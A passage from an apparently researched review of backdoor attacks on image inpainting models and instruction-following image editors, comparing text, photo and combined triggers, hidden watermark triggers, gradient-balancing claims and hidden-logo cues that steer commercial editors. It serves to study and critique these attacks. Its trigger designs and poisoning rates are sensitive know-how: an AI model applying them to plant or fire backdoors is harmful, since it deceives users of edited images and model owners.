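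A second experiment trained one model with two targets, a hat and a shoe. The generator takes the target picture as an input, so it can compute either a "hat" trigger or a "shoe" trigger for any photo.

| Model | FID, clean photos | LPIPS, clean photos | MSE from the hat | MSE from the shoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Backdoored, hat only | 1.01 | 0.064 | 0.00685 | – |
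| Backdoored, hat and shoe | 1.02 | 0.063 | 0.00144 | 0.00207 |

The attack worked. Li and colleagues give no ASR, but the average error implies a minimum. Since squared errors can't be negative, an average of 0.00685 means at most 6.85% of the outputs have an MSE above 0.1, the threshold Chen and colleagues used. If both papers measured pixels on the same scale, the ASR by that criterion was at least 93% with one target and at least 97% for each of two targets.

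The figures vary in unexpected ways, though. The model with two targets reproduced the hat more accurately than the model trained on the hat alone. When Li and colleagues tested the backdoor as an ownership mark, again with the hat, the average MSE was 0.026, nearly four times the figure in the table. That average guarantees only that the ASR was at least 74%. They don't explain the difference, but they report one result for each set-up, so ordinary variation between training runs could be responsible.

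The scores for clean photos can understate the damage a backdoor does to an inpainting model. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MixBridge*, a study of backdoors in restoration models, point out that an inpainting model generates only the missing part of a picture and leaves the rest intact. A score for the whole picture therefore dilutes any damage to the model's ability to fill holes.

Neither FID nor LPIPS takes the text into account. If the backdoored model filled the road with convincing gravel when the user had asked for snow, both scores might hardly change. The results support the claim that the model still fills holes plausibly, but not that it still follows instructions. Li and colleagues report no measure of how well it follows them, which matters because the attack is designed to make the model ignore text in some cases.

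Li and colleagues don't give the inpainting model's poison rate. They tested different poison rates, samplers and defences only on unconditional models. They also measured the effect of the size limit only on unconditional models, though they show example pictures from the inpainting model at limits of 0.04 and 0.06, with stronger patterns at 0.06.

### What the attacker has to control

Besides controlling the training, the attacker has to deliver the trigger. This means running the generator on every photo meant to set off the backdoor, and the generator requires the mask as well as the photo. In the experiment, Li and colleagues masked each photo before adding the trigger. Someone who posts a photo online can't do this, because they don't know which part a stranger will erase.

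An attacker could guess which region the user will erase and add the trigger for that mask to the photo in advance. If the user erased a different region, part of the trigger would disappear and the rest wouldn't match the user's mask. The attack might still work, since the denoiser was trained on triggers for many masks, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this. Nor do they report whether the trigger survives if someone compresses or resizes the photo.

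As tested, the attack requires someone who can change the photo after the user has masked it. A malicious plug-in that prepares photos for a model on another computer could do this, but someone who controls the whole editing program could show the user a hat without needing a backdoor. The method is better suited to a model owner checking whether a suspect model is a copy of theirs, because the owner can choose both the photo and the mask.

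The target also causes a difficulty for the attacker, because the backdoored model returns the complete hat picture, even in the areas that the user wanted to keep. If the editing program pastes the original pixels back outside the mask, the user gets the street photo with a fragment of hat where the road should be. Without this step, a user who asks for a snowy road gets the whole hat picture and will know that something is wrong.

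### Are the triggers really invisible?

In their account of earlier work, Chen and colleagues write that Li and colleagues' triggers "remain perceptible to human observers", but they give no measurement. Li and colleagues' evidence that the triggers are invisible is also thin, consisting of the size limit and some example pictures.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how close an altered picture is to the original, allows a rough comparison. It is measured in decibels, and higher means closer. A trigger that changed every pixel value by the full 0.04 would give a PSNR of 28 decibels if the values run from 0 to 1, and 34 if they run from −1 to 1. Any trigger within the limit would score at least as high.

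Chen and colleagues' own two successful watermarks averaged 28.4 and 31.9 decibels, and the team describes the marked photos as perceptually similar to the originals. By this measure, Li and colleagues' triggers are about as faint as the watermarks Chen's team calls invisible.

However, PSNR does not depend on where in the photo the changes fall. A pattern that disappears among leaves can be obvious in a clear sky, so Chen and colleagues could still be right about some photos. Settling this would require asking people to pick out the triggered photos from a mixed set.

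### Has anyone repeated it, or done it at a higher resolution?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the inpainting attack or a backdoor in a text-guided inpainting model at a modern resolution. This gap is large because a photo of 512 by 512 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as the pictures in the experiment. Many current models also compress the photo with an image encoder before the denoiser receives it, which might remove a faint pattern.

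Li and colleagues ran one test at 256 by 256 pixels, but on an unconditional model that generates faces. They used a single fixed trigger with a looser size limit of 0.2, and a poison rate of 30%. Training from scratch took about 12 days. The MSE from the target image, a cat, was 0.0046. This suggests that nested training can work on larger pictures. However, a pattern of that strength is much easier to hide in random noise than in a photo.

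The one independent check of their method, also on unconditional models, produced much worse results than they had reported. For the benchmark *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with a cat as the target and a poison rate of 10%. They got an MSE of 0.095 and an FID of 58.19, the worst results among the four attacks on unconditional models that they compared. With the same target, Li and colleagues had reported MSEs of at most 0.003 and FIDs around 13.

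That result should not count too heavily against the original. The benchmark lists a grey box as the trigger for this attack, which makes little sense for a method that learns its own trigger, so the re-run may have departed from the original procedure. The re-run does show that the attack is hard to reproduce from its description, which is a reason to treat the inpainting figures as provisional until someone else obtains them.

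*MixBridge* contains the closest later attack on inpainting. It uses diffusion bridges, which start from the damaged photo instead of random noise and gradually turn it into the repaired one. To backdoor such a model, Qin and colleagues only had to include training pairs in which the damaged photo carried a trigger and the "repaired" photo was the attacker's target. They used 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet photos, with irregular masks covering 20 to 30% of each.

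A single network with one backdoor produced the target for 90 to 100% of the triggered photos, depending on the target. With three backdoors, the average was 90%. Combining four networks, one for ordinary repairs and one for each backdoor, raised the average to 99%. An output counted as a success if its CLIP similarity to the target was more than 0.7, which allows more deviation than a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

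Here the backdoor did harm the model's normal performance. FID on clean photos rose from 14.1 to about 24 with one backdoor in a single network, and to 18.7 with three backdoors in the combined model. This is probably partly because every task got an equal share of the training data, so with one backdoor, half of the examples were poisoned. Still, the increase is much larger than Li and colleagues' change from 1.00 to 1.01, and it would be useful to know whether text-guided inpainting at this size suffers in the same way.

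The *MixBridge* triggers were visible patches, so these results provide little evidence about faint ones. *GoodDiffusion* provides some, using networks that learned a separate mark for each photo, at the same resolution and with the same kind of mask as *MixBridge*. In all four inpainting models that Qin and colleagues tested, no unmarked photo produced a usable repair, and at most 0.06% of marked photos wrongly produced the warning. A model can therefore learn to distinguish marked from unmarked photos very reliably at 256 by 256 pixels.

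But those marks were allowed to change the photo more than Li and colleagues' triggers were. Each marked photo was a blend of 90% original and 10% mark, with no cap as tight as 0.04 on the change to any one value. The *MixBridge* models and the *GoodDiffusion* inpainting models also don't take text, so the marks never had to override a prompt such as "a road covered in snow".

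## Does a trigger work better in the instruction, in the picture, or in both?

When someone asks an instruction-following editor to "make it snow" in a street photo, the trigger could be a white square in the photo, an exclamation mark after "snow", or both. So far, text triggers have generally worked better than small patches in the photo. When researchers train an editor on both triggers at once, it mostly learns to respond to the text and ignores the patch.

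The evidence comes mainly from two papers. *TrojanEdit* (Guo and colleagues) compares triggers in photos, in instructions and in both. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each trigger contributes when an editor has trained on both (a "modality" is a kind of input, such as text or pictures). *TrojanEdit* is broader, but parts of it contradict each other, so its results are most credible where Wang and colleagues' findings agree.

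### Comparing triggers across editors

Guo and colleagues trained each of four editors for 3,000 steps at a poison rate of 4%. Their attack puts a 16-by-16-pixel white patch in the photo and "!" in the instruction. They compared it with nine older attacks that use only one trigger. Five alter the photo. BadDiffusion stamps a patch on it, TrojDiff blends in a pattern, WaNet warps it slightly, Refool adds a fake reflection and Color shifts its colours. The other four alter the text. VillanDiffusion adds a word, while BAGM, PSF and BadT2I were designed for text-to-image generators.

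The table gives averages over the four editors, with a fixed picture as the target. The last column is the CLIP similarity between clean photos and their edited versions.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR | EAR | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Photo | 71.75% | 2.00% | 82.65% |
| TrojDiff | Photo | 68.00% | 12.63% | 81.53% |
| WaNet | Photo | 65.50% | 2.00% | 83.43% |
| Refool | Photo | 57.25% | 14.13% | 80.69% |
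| Color | Photo | 49.50% | 27.50% | 81.29% |
| BAGM | Text | 91.75% | 11.50% | 71.75% |
| VillanDiffusion | Text | 90.00% | 5.00% | 70.25% |
| PSF | Text | 89.75% | 19.50% | 74.25% |
| BadT2I | Text | 30.75% | 27.50% | 75.00% |
| TrojanEdit | Both | 97.75% | 0.25% | 81.25% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that text triggers consistently beat photo triggers, but BadT2I did worse than all five photo attacks. PSF's lead is also smaller than it looks, because it produced the target for 19.5% of clean inputs. Its trigger therefore raised the rate at which the target appeared by about 70 percentage points, about as much as BadDiffusion's patch. BAGM's trigger raised it by 80 points and VillanDiffusion's by 85.

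The combined attack has the highest ASR, but it differs from the others in its triggers and its training, so we can't tell from the table whether combining triggers helped. Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a separate test on InstructPix2Pix, using the same patch and the same "!" without their method for balancing the two. The ASR was 96.45% with only "!" and 96.35% with both, so adding the patch didn't raise it. When they used both triggers with the balancing method, the ASR was 98.83%. That gain of about two points is too small to rely on, because the classifier that counted the successes makes errors.

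Guo and colleagues published an earlier and quite different version of the paper in November 2024, which covered only InstructPix2Pix. With a fixed picture as the target and a poison rate of 10%, a patch in the photo reached an ASR of 95%, while "!" and the word "trigger" each reached 100%. The difference was larger when the attacker had less data or time. A text trigger needed a poison rate of about 1% and 500 training steps, whereas the patch needed at least 6% and 2,000 steps. Much of text's advantage therefore seems to be that the editor learns it sooner.

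The revised table may reuse some older measurements. On InstructPix2Pix with a fixed picture as the target, both versions report EARs of 2.5%, 15%, 2.5%, 17.5% and 30% for the five photo attacks, even though the poison rate fell from 10% to 4% and two of the five rows are now labelled as different attacks. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all five numbers exactly.

### Were all four editors diffusion models?

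*TrojanEdit* presents its attack as targeting diffusion-based editors and lists InstructPix2Pix, SDEdit-OC, SDEdit-E and T2L as the four it tested. However, SDEdit-OC and SDEdit-E are variants of the same diffusion method, and T2L does not use diffusion.

SDEdit-OC and SDEdit-E are the same method with different text. In *ImageBrush* (2023), which Guo and colleagues cite for SDEdit-OC, "OC" means that SDEdit received a caption of the finished picture, such as "a street in the snow", and "E" means that it received the edit instruction, such as "make it snow". Brooks and colleagues had earlier compared InstructPix2Pix with the same two set-ups. Similar results for SDEdit-OC and SDEdit-E therefore don't independently confirm that the attack works on different editors.

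*Text2LIVE* (Bar-Tal, Ofri-Amar and colleagues, 2022) edits photos without a diffusion model. It trains a new generator from scratch for each photo and prompt. The generator produces a layer of colour and opacity that goes over the photo, and training adjusts this layer until the result matches the text according to CLIP.

With T2L, each user trains a new editor for each edit, so a malicious supplier has no trained editor to backdoor. An attacker could perhaps tamper with CLIP or the training program, but Guo and colleagues describe neither. They report an ASR of 98% for the combined trigger on T2L, but that figure is not usable evidence because they do not explain what they trained.

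SDEdit is a smaller problem because, although it needs no training of its own, Guo and colleagues presumably fine-tuned the text-to-image model underneath it. Their description of the attack clearly makes sense for only one of the four, InstructPix2Pix.

### Do text triggers damage ordinary edits?

On clean photos, the editors with text triggers scored 70% to 75% for similarity to the original, while those with photo triggers scored 81% to 83%. The editors with the combined trigger scored 81.25%. Guo and colleagues conclude that text triggers do more damage to ordinary editing and that adding a patch avoids most of that damage. Their example pictures also show the editors with text triggers doing visibly worse at adding snow to a clean photo.

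In the first version of the paper, the editor with a text trigger often changed parts of the photo that it should have left alone. Training an editor to discard the whole photo because of one word in the instruction may make it worse at preserving photos in general. But in that version, a combined trigger caused an amount of damage between that of a patch and that of a word, and in the revised version it causes about as much as a patch.

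It is uncertain how much damage a patch does, because the revised comparison includes no score for an editor without a backdoor. The results for the other target, a black-and-white style, also seem to contain an error. BAGM's similarity scores on the four editors are 87, 85, 83 and 80, and the combined trigger's are 95, 98, 96 and 95. Both sets are identical to the corresponding ASRs, so someone probably copied numbers into the wrong table. The scores for the fixed-picture target don't have this problem.

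### How the balancing method is supposed to work

Guo and colleagues wanted a backdoor that activates only when both triggers are present. This helps an attacker because users often type "!" anyway, and if the punctuation alone were enough, anybody who wrote "make it snow!" would discover the backdoor.

Their explanation for why editors ignore the patch concerns gradients. A gradient tells the training program which way to change each of the model's weights, and its size (norm) determines how large the change is. Guo and colleagues argue that the text trigger produces larger gradients and so takes over the training. Their remedy computes one gradient, $G_{\text{text}}$, from inputs with only the text trigger and another, $G_{\text{vis}}$, from inputs with only the patch. It then rescales both and adds them together. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

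$$\rho=\frac{\lVert G_{\text{text}}\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{vis}}\rVert},\qquad \tilde G_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{\rho}\,G_{\text{text}},\qquad \tilde G_{\text{vis}}=\rho\,G_{\text{vis}}$$

This rule swaps the gradients' sizes instead of balancing them. If the text gradient has a norm of 10 and the patch gradient a norm of 1, then $\rho$ is 10, so the text gradient shrinks to 1 and the patch gradient grows to 10. The patch then dominates as much as the text did before. Using $\sqrt{\rho}$ instead would make both norms about 3.16.

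The swap could even slow learning of the patch later in training. As the editor learns the text trigger, the error on those examples falls, and their gradient usually shrinks too. If it fell to 1 while the patch gradient was 10, the rule would enlarge the text gradient and shrink the patch gradient, even though the editor still has to learn the patch. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022), which Guo and colleagues cite as an inspiration, describes a more conservative rule that slows learning from whichever input is ahead and leaves the other unchanged.

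Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that, without balancing, the text trigger must eventually crowd out the patch. They assume that the text gradients are on average at least $\gamma$ times as large as the patch gradients, with $\gamma > 1$. They derive from this that the total change due to the patch is at most $1/\gamma$ of the total change due to the text, and conclude that this ratio tends to zero as training continues.

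That last step is wrong, because a ratio can stay below $1/\gamma$ without approaching zero. For example, if every text gradient has a norm of 2, every patch gradient has a norm of 1, and the directions never change, the ratio stays at one half no matter how many steps are taken.

Even the bound of $1/\gamma$ doesn't follow. A sum of gradients can be no longer than their separate lengths added together, but the proof assumes it is at least that long. Text gradients can partly cancel, so they could add up to less than the patch gradients. The theorem also relies on a fourth condition, C4, that Guo and colleagues never state.

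Even if the proof were sound, it would not answer the main question, because it assumes that text produces larger gradients, which is what needs explaining. Guo and colleagues publish no measurements of either gradient.

### An ablation that doesn't match the algorithm

To test the balancing method, Guo and colleagues trained InstructPix2Pix with it and without it, then tried each trigger on its own:

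| Trigger in the input | ASR without balancing | ASR with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 0% | 0% |
| "!" only | 96.45% | 0% |
| Both | 96.35% | 98.83% |

The right-hand column describes a nearly perfect backdoor that requires both triggers, but the published algorithm should produce an editor that responds to either one. The algorithm trains the editor to return the target for "!" alone and for the patch alone. No step computes a gradient from an input that contains both, and none trains on clean examples.

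The first version of the paper contains a more likely explanation. Guo and colleagues added training examples that had only one of the two triggers and paired them with ordinary pictures, so that one trigger alone would not activate the backdoor. When they left these examples out, the editor learned only the text trigger. If the later experiments kept these examples, the examples may explain the result that the paper attributes to gradient balancing.

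The technique is older than *TrojanEdit*. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, used it on models that answer questions about pictures. They found that a model trained only on examples with both triggers usually learned to respond to just one, mostly the one in the text. So they divided the poisoned examples into three equal parts. One part had both triggers and the attacker's answer, while the other two each had a single trigger and kept the correct answer.

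The results depended heavily on the patch. With a plain coloured square, the two triggers together produced the attacker's answer 78.5% of the time, and the text trigger alone produced it 22.7% of the time. Walmer and colleagues then designed a patch to produce a strong, consistent response in the object detector that processed the picture for the model. With that patch, the rates were 98.3% for the two triggers together and 1.1% for the text trigger alone.

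*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in models that take pictures and text and reply in text, shows that the technique can be unreliable. One test used a patch of random noise and a made-up word as the triggers, with a refusal to answer as the target. Adding single-trigger examples cut the ASR of the word alone from 99.8% to 9.8% in Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 100% to 79.1% in LLaVA-1.5. The 0% for "!" alone in *TrojanEdit* is unusually low compared with these results, and somebody should repeat the experiment before others rely on it.

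### Measuring how much each trigger contributes

ASR can be high with both triggers present even if only one of them works. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a way to measure how much each trigger contributes. For each test photo, they produce four outputs: one with no trigger, one with only the photo trigger, one with only the text trigger, and one with both. Each output's score, $v$, is its CLIP similarity to the target minus its CLIP similarity to the correct clean result, so a higher $v$ means the output is closer to the attacker's target.

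They divide the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each player the average of what that player adds. With $I$ for the photo trigger, $T$ for the text trigger and $\varnothing$ for neither, the two shares are

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_I&=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]\\ \phi_T&=\tfrac12\big[v(T)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(I)\big]\end{aligned}$$

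A separate measure, the interaction, shows whether the two triggers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects:

$$\mathcal I=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

Suppose the four scores are −0.50 with no trigger, −0.45 with the photo trigger, 0.45 with the text trigger and 0.47 with both. The photo trigger raises the score by 0.05 when the text is clean and by 0.02 when the text trigger is present, so its share is the average, 0.035. The text trigger raises it by 0.95 and 0.92, so its share is 0.935. The shares add up to 0.97, the whole rise from −0.50 to 0.47. The interaction is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03.

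The table compares this example with two other invented cases:

| Type of backdoor | No trigger | Photo only | Text only | Both | Photo's share | Text's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominates | −0.50 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.035 | 0.935 | −0.03 |
| Either trigger is enough | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both triggers are necessary | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 |

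The shares are equal in the last two cases, although the backdoors behave very differently. Only the interaction tells them apart.

### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix with three pairs of triggers and a cat as the target. In what they call AND poisoning, every poisoned example contains both triggers. OR poisoning uses three equal groups of poisoned examples, one with only the photo trigger, one with only the text trigger and one with both. Each group was 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, so OR poisoning altered up to 30% of it. The trigger pairs, poisoning methods and percentages made 18 combinations.

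The table gives the range of results for each pair. The last two columns come from separate editors that Wang and colleagues trained on only one kind of trigger.

| Trigger pair | Photo's share | Text's share | Interaction | ASR, trained on photo trigger only | ASR, trained on text trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box and "mignneko" | 0.004 to 0.034 | 0.89 to 0.97 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 77.6% | 99.6% |
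| Eyeglasses and "anonymous" | 0.093 to 0.140 | 0.74 to 0.89 | −0.22 to −0.15 | 60.9% | 99.6% |
| Stop sign and "latte coffee" | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.93 to 1.00 | about −0.01 | 69.8% | 99.6% |

The text trigger accounted for most of the attack's effect in all 18 combinations. This is unsurprising with AND poisoning, because both triggers are always present in the poisoned examples. The editor can reduce its error by responding to either one, and training does not penalise it for ignoring the other.

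The OR results are more informative because a third of the poisoned examples had the photo trigger alone, and the editor could handle those correctly only by learning to respond to it. It mostly didn't, even though the same photo triggers reached ASRs of 61% to 78% in editors poisoned with only one of them. This suggests that learning the text trigger interferes with learning the photo trigger. But Wang and colleagues don't give the poison rate for the single-trigger editors, which may have been trained on more examples of the photo trigger.

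Wang and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy or interference, and describe combining the triggers as slightly counterproductive. Their averages fit redundancy better. For the eyeglasses pair with OR poisoning at 5%, the eyeglasses have an effect of 0.229 alone but only 0.011 when the text trigger is already present. These figures come from taking the photo trigger's share, 0.120, and respectively subtracting or adding half the interaction, which is −0.109.

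Adding the photo trigger to the text trigger changed the score by between −0.003 and +0.067 across all 18 combinations, so it never lowered the score meaningfully. The photo trigger can add little when the text trigger has already produced the cat.

A more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues trained the model to copy clean images rather than edit them. The model had the design of InstructPix2Pix, but its clean examples were captioned faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and the correct output was the same face unchanged.

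This may exaggerate the advantage of text. A model that only has to copy a photo doesn't need the caption, so it can use the text input solely to detect the trigger. It also has to reproduce every detail of the photo, and a white box is one more detail. In real editing, the model needs the text for every clean example. Wang and colleagues don't report whether their backdoored models could still follow an instruction such as "make it snow".

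*TrojanEdit* is not clearly better on this point. Its data came from LAION-400M, which has captioned pictures but no editing instructions or finished edits. The revised paper doesn't explain where the correct results for its clean examples came from.

### Why might text have the advantage?

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why text triggers might work better. The first, which Guo and colleagues also suggest, is that text may produce stronger and more consistent gradients. The second is that a picture contains far more information than a short text, so the model discards fine details such as a small patch while it learns to combine the two. In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues also proposed that text directly guides what the editor generates, while the editor may treat a patch as style or noise. Neither team tested these explanations.

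Another possible reason is that InstructPix2Pix's guidance formula has separate scales for the photo, $s_I$, and the instruction, $s_T$. A text trigger affects only the prediction that uses both inputs, and guidance multiplies any change $\delta$ in that prediction by $s_T$.

A photo trigger also affects the photo-only prediction. If it changes both predictions by $\delta$, the changes cancel in the text term, which is the difference between the two predictions, and the total effect is $s_I\delta$. Brooks and colleagues set $s_T$ to 7.5 and varied $s_I$ from 1.0 to 2.2 when they measured the trade-off between preserving the photo and following the instruction. At those settings, guidance would amplify a text trigger about three to seven times as much as an equally well-learned photo trigger.

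Both teams judged success by the finished pictures, so guidance could make a partly learned text trigger look fully effective. Neither paper reports running the same backdoored editors with both guidance scales set to 1, which would show how much of the gap comes from sampling and how much from training.

How weak a photo trigger is also depends on the trigger chosen. In *BackdoorVLM*, at a poison rate of about 1%, a small patch of noise never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer, but a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole photo did so 97.3% of the time. At 5%, the small patch also made the model refuse more than 99% of the time.

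The results for editors are less consistent. In the first version of *TrojanEdit*, with a fixed picture as the target, a blended pattern reached an ASR of 82%, while the patch reached 95%. Without any text trigger, the better of Chen and colleagues' hidden watermarks did about as well as that patch, but only with their additional loss. A photo trigger can therefore work nearly as well as text if it is suitably designed and the attacker has enough control over training.

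### What the two papers support together

Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that InstructPix2Pix learns a text trigger more easily than a small patch, and that an editor trained on both triggers together relies almost entirely on the text unless something in the training prevents it. They used different triggers, data and scoring methods, and Wang and colleagues don't cite *TrojanEdit*, so their agreement makes these findings fairly solid for InstructPix2Pix.

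This result may not extend to newer editors. FLUX.1 Kontext, for example, puts the input photo's tokens in the same sequence as those of the image being generated, which might give a trigger in the photo more influence. Neither team tested an editor of that kind.

*TrojanEdit* is inconsistent about which input dominates. Guo and colleagues write in the abstract that it is often the visual input, but in the introduction that it is typically the text. Their theorem and ablation both point to text, and Wang and colleagues also found that text dominates, so the abstract is probably mistaken.

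Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding a second trigger, while Guo and colleagues report that their *TrojanEdit* backdoor needs both. Both results could be true, because Wang and colleagues tried neither gradient balancing nor single-trigger examples with normal outputs. Applying their interaction measure to *TrojanEdit* could help settle the question. If the backdoor really needs both triggers, its interaction should be strongly positive, whereas all 18 of Wang and colleagues' values were negative.

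Even if a two-trigger backdoor works as Guo and colleagues describe, it is harder to use than either trigger alone, because an attacker who posts a marked photo online rarely controls what a stranger will type. The attacker could get around this by choosing a text trigger that people type anyway. If the trigger were "!", the model would edit a marked street photo normally for a user who wrote "make it snow" but turn it into a cat for one who wrote "make it snow!"

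## Can a trigger be hidden in an ordinary photo and survive normal handling?

Someone editing a photo would probably notice a white square stamped on it, so Chen and colleagues used invisible watermarks as triggers. These are faint patterns that a program adds to a picture, usually so the owner can identify it later. With the best of the three watermarks they tried, a backdoored InstructPix2Pix produced the attacker's target for nearly all marked photos and for none of the clean ones. The trigger usually survived JPEG compression but rarely rotation, cropping or blurring.

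### Turning a watermark into a trigger

A modern watermarking system consists of two neural networks, one that hides a short message in a picture and one that reads it back. Chen and colleagues needed only the first, because the editing model learns to recognise the watermark. They hid the same 100-bit message in every poisoned photo.

They compared three existing systems. StegaStamp hides messages that a camera can read from a printed photo. RoSteALS hides them in an image encoder's latent. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced VINE, which is designed to survive editing by AI.

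Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the public InstructPix2Pix model for 50 epochs on 256-by-256-pixel images and tested it on 1,000 more. The clean branch of the training paired unmarked photos with correct edits, while the poisoned branch paired marked photos with the attacker's target.

Both branches use the ordinary denoising loss, plus a second loss that compares finished pictures. To compute it, the program takes the denoiser's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ and works out what the finished latent would be if that prediction were right:

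$$\hat z=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It then decodes $\hat z$ into pixels and measures the MSE from the correct edit or the target. The total loss is the sum of all four terms.

Chen and colleagues say only that the denoising loss was insufficient by itself. The algebra suggests a reason. If $z$ is the true latent and $\epsilon$ the true noise, then

$$\lVert\hat z-z\rVert^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2$$

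This multiplies the error by 0.11 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9 and the picture is still clear, and by 9 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.1 and the picture is almost all noise. Decoding changes these weights somewhat, but the second loss still weights the noisy steps far more heavily. Those steps come first in generation and determine whether the result will be a snowy street or the target.

They also trained editors with each loss alone. The last column shows whether clean photos changed in the same direction as the text. The original InstructPix2Pix scored 0.207 on this measure.

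| Watermark | Loss | ASR | EAR | CLIP direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Denoising only | 62.4% | 11.2% | 0.194 |
| StegaStamp | Finished picture only | 95.8% | 0.8% | 0.154 |
| StegaStamp | Both | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.208 |
| RoSteALS | Denoising only | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.164 |
| RoSteALS | Finished picture only | 95.2% | 2.4% | 0.161 |
| RoSteALS | Both | 89.4% | 0.3% | 0.211 |

The second loss makes the backdoor reliable, and the denoising loss preserves the model's ability to edit. With the denoising loss alone, the target appeared almost as often for clean photos as for photos with the RoSteALS trigger. The only evidence that poisoned data alone can plant such a backdoor therefore comes from the StegaStamp trigger.

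The backdoored editors also preserved clean photos less well. With StegaStamp, CLIP similarity between the original and the edited photo fell from 0.822 to 0.759. It's unclear whether the backdoor caused this drop, because Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune a clean editor on the same data for comparison.

### Fainter triggers are less reliable

The faintest watermark made the worst trigger. Higher PSNR and lower LPIPS both mean that the marked photo is closer to the original.

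| Watermark | PSNR | LPIPS | ASR | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 37.9 dB | 0.003 | 55.2% | 11.4% |
| StegaStamp | 31.9 dB | 0.055 | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| RoSteALS | 28.4 dB | 0.031 | 89.4% | 0.3% |

VINE missed many marked photos and produced the target for about one clean photo in nine, as one would expect from a trigger that the denoiser can barely detect. If marked and clean photos look almost the same to the denoiser, the model is trained to give different results for nearly identical inputs and will sometimes give the wrong one. Poisoning more data doesn't solve this: at higher poison rates, RoSteALS nearly matched StegaStamp's ASR, but its EAR also rose.

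The size of the change to the pixels is not the whole explanation, because RoSteALS changes them more than StegaStamp does and still works slightly less well. Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how far the watermark moves the photo's latent:

$$r=\lVert\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{marked}})-\mathcal{E}(x)\rVert$$

This is plausible, since the denoiser receives the latent and never the pixels. StegaStamp had the largest average distance and the highest ASR.

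But three watermarks are too few to establish the rule, because an unrelated property would have a one in six chance of matching the order of their ASRs. LPIPS also matches that order, so we can't tell from these data whether distance in the latent or some other difference is responsible. The comparison was also slightly uneven. Chen and colleagues trained StegaStamp themselves but used the released versions of the other two watermarks, and they had to train the VINE editor with smaller batches because of memory limits.

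Another of their experiments suggests that distance isn't all that matters. They trained editors with several targets, each tied to a different hidden message, and the attack success rate stayed stable as they added more targets. Different messages from the same watermarking system presumably move the latent about equally far, so the editor must also respond to the direction of the movement to produce the right target.

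VINE's mark survives the image encoder, so erasure there can't explain VINE's failure either. Lu and colleagues edited VINE-marked photos with InstructPix2Pix, and VINE's own reading network still detected the mark in 96% or 97% of the results, depending on the version. They had set the detector to raise a false alarm on only one clean picture in 1,000. The mark can reach the edited picture only through the encoder and the denoiser, so it must survive both. The editor apparently has trouble learning to act on it.

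A better test would vary the strength of a single watermark. *Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with SDEdit-style image-to-image generation. Its trigger is a copy of the target, hidden in the photo by altering the photo's frequency components (the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the picture). In the main tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.6% and 99.5%.

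A coefficient controls how strongly the hidden picture shows. Its outline was easy to see at 0.25 and nearly invisible below 0.1. The attack still worked well at 0.05, but at 0.01 the quality of the model's pictures collapsed. *Parasite* suggests that the model could no longer detect the hidden picture, which would be a more severe form of VINE's problem.

How well the trigger works also depends on how much noise the user adds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target was clear at 0.2, blended with the background at 0.4 and 0.6, and disappeared above 0.8. At the usual SDEdit settings of 0.3 to 0.6, the user might therefore get a mixture of the photo and the target.

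### Can people see the triggers?

Neither team asked people whether they could spot the marks. Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) did in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, a study of a related attack that needs no backdoor in the editor. They hid faint logos in pictures and had ordinary commercial editors edit the pictures. For example, when told to add a car, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes put the hidden Mercedes-Benz logo on it.

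To hide a logo, they changed the colour values of every pixel within its shape by a fixed amount, on a scale of 0 to 255. Volunteers missed 70% to 88% of the logos, depending on the design, when the change was 5, but only 30% to 67% when it was 10. The limit of 0.04 that Li and colleagues set for their learned triggers equals about 5 or 10 on this scale, depending on the range of pixel values they used.

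The comparison is loose, because a logo is a familiar shape and a watermark is spread across the photo. But it shows that a change this small can still be visible. With a change of only 2, the Mercedes-Benz logo appeared in 45% of edits to plain pictures and 1% of edits to detailed ones. That is inconvenient for an attacker, because people also notice faint patterns most easily in plain areas.

### Which changes destroy the trigger?

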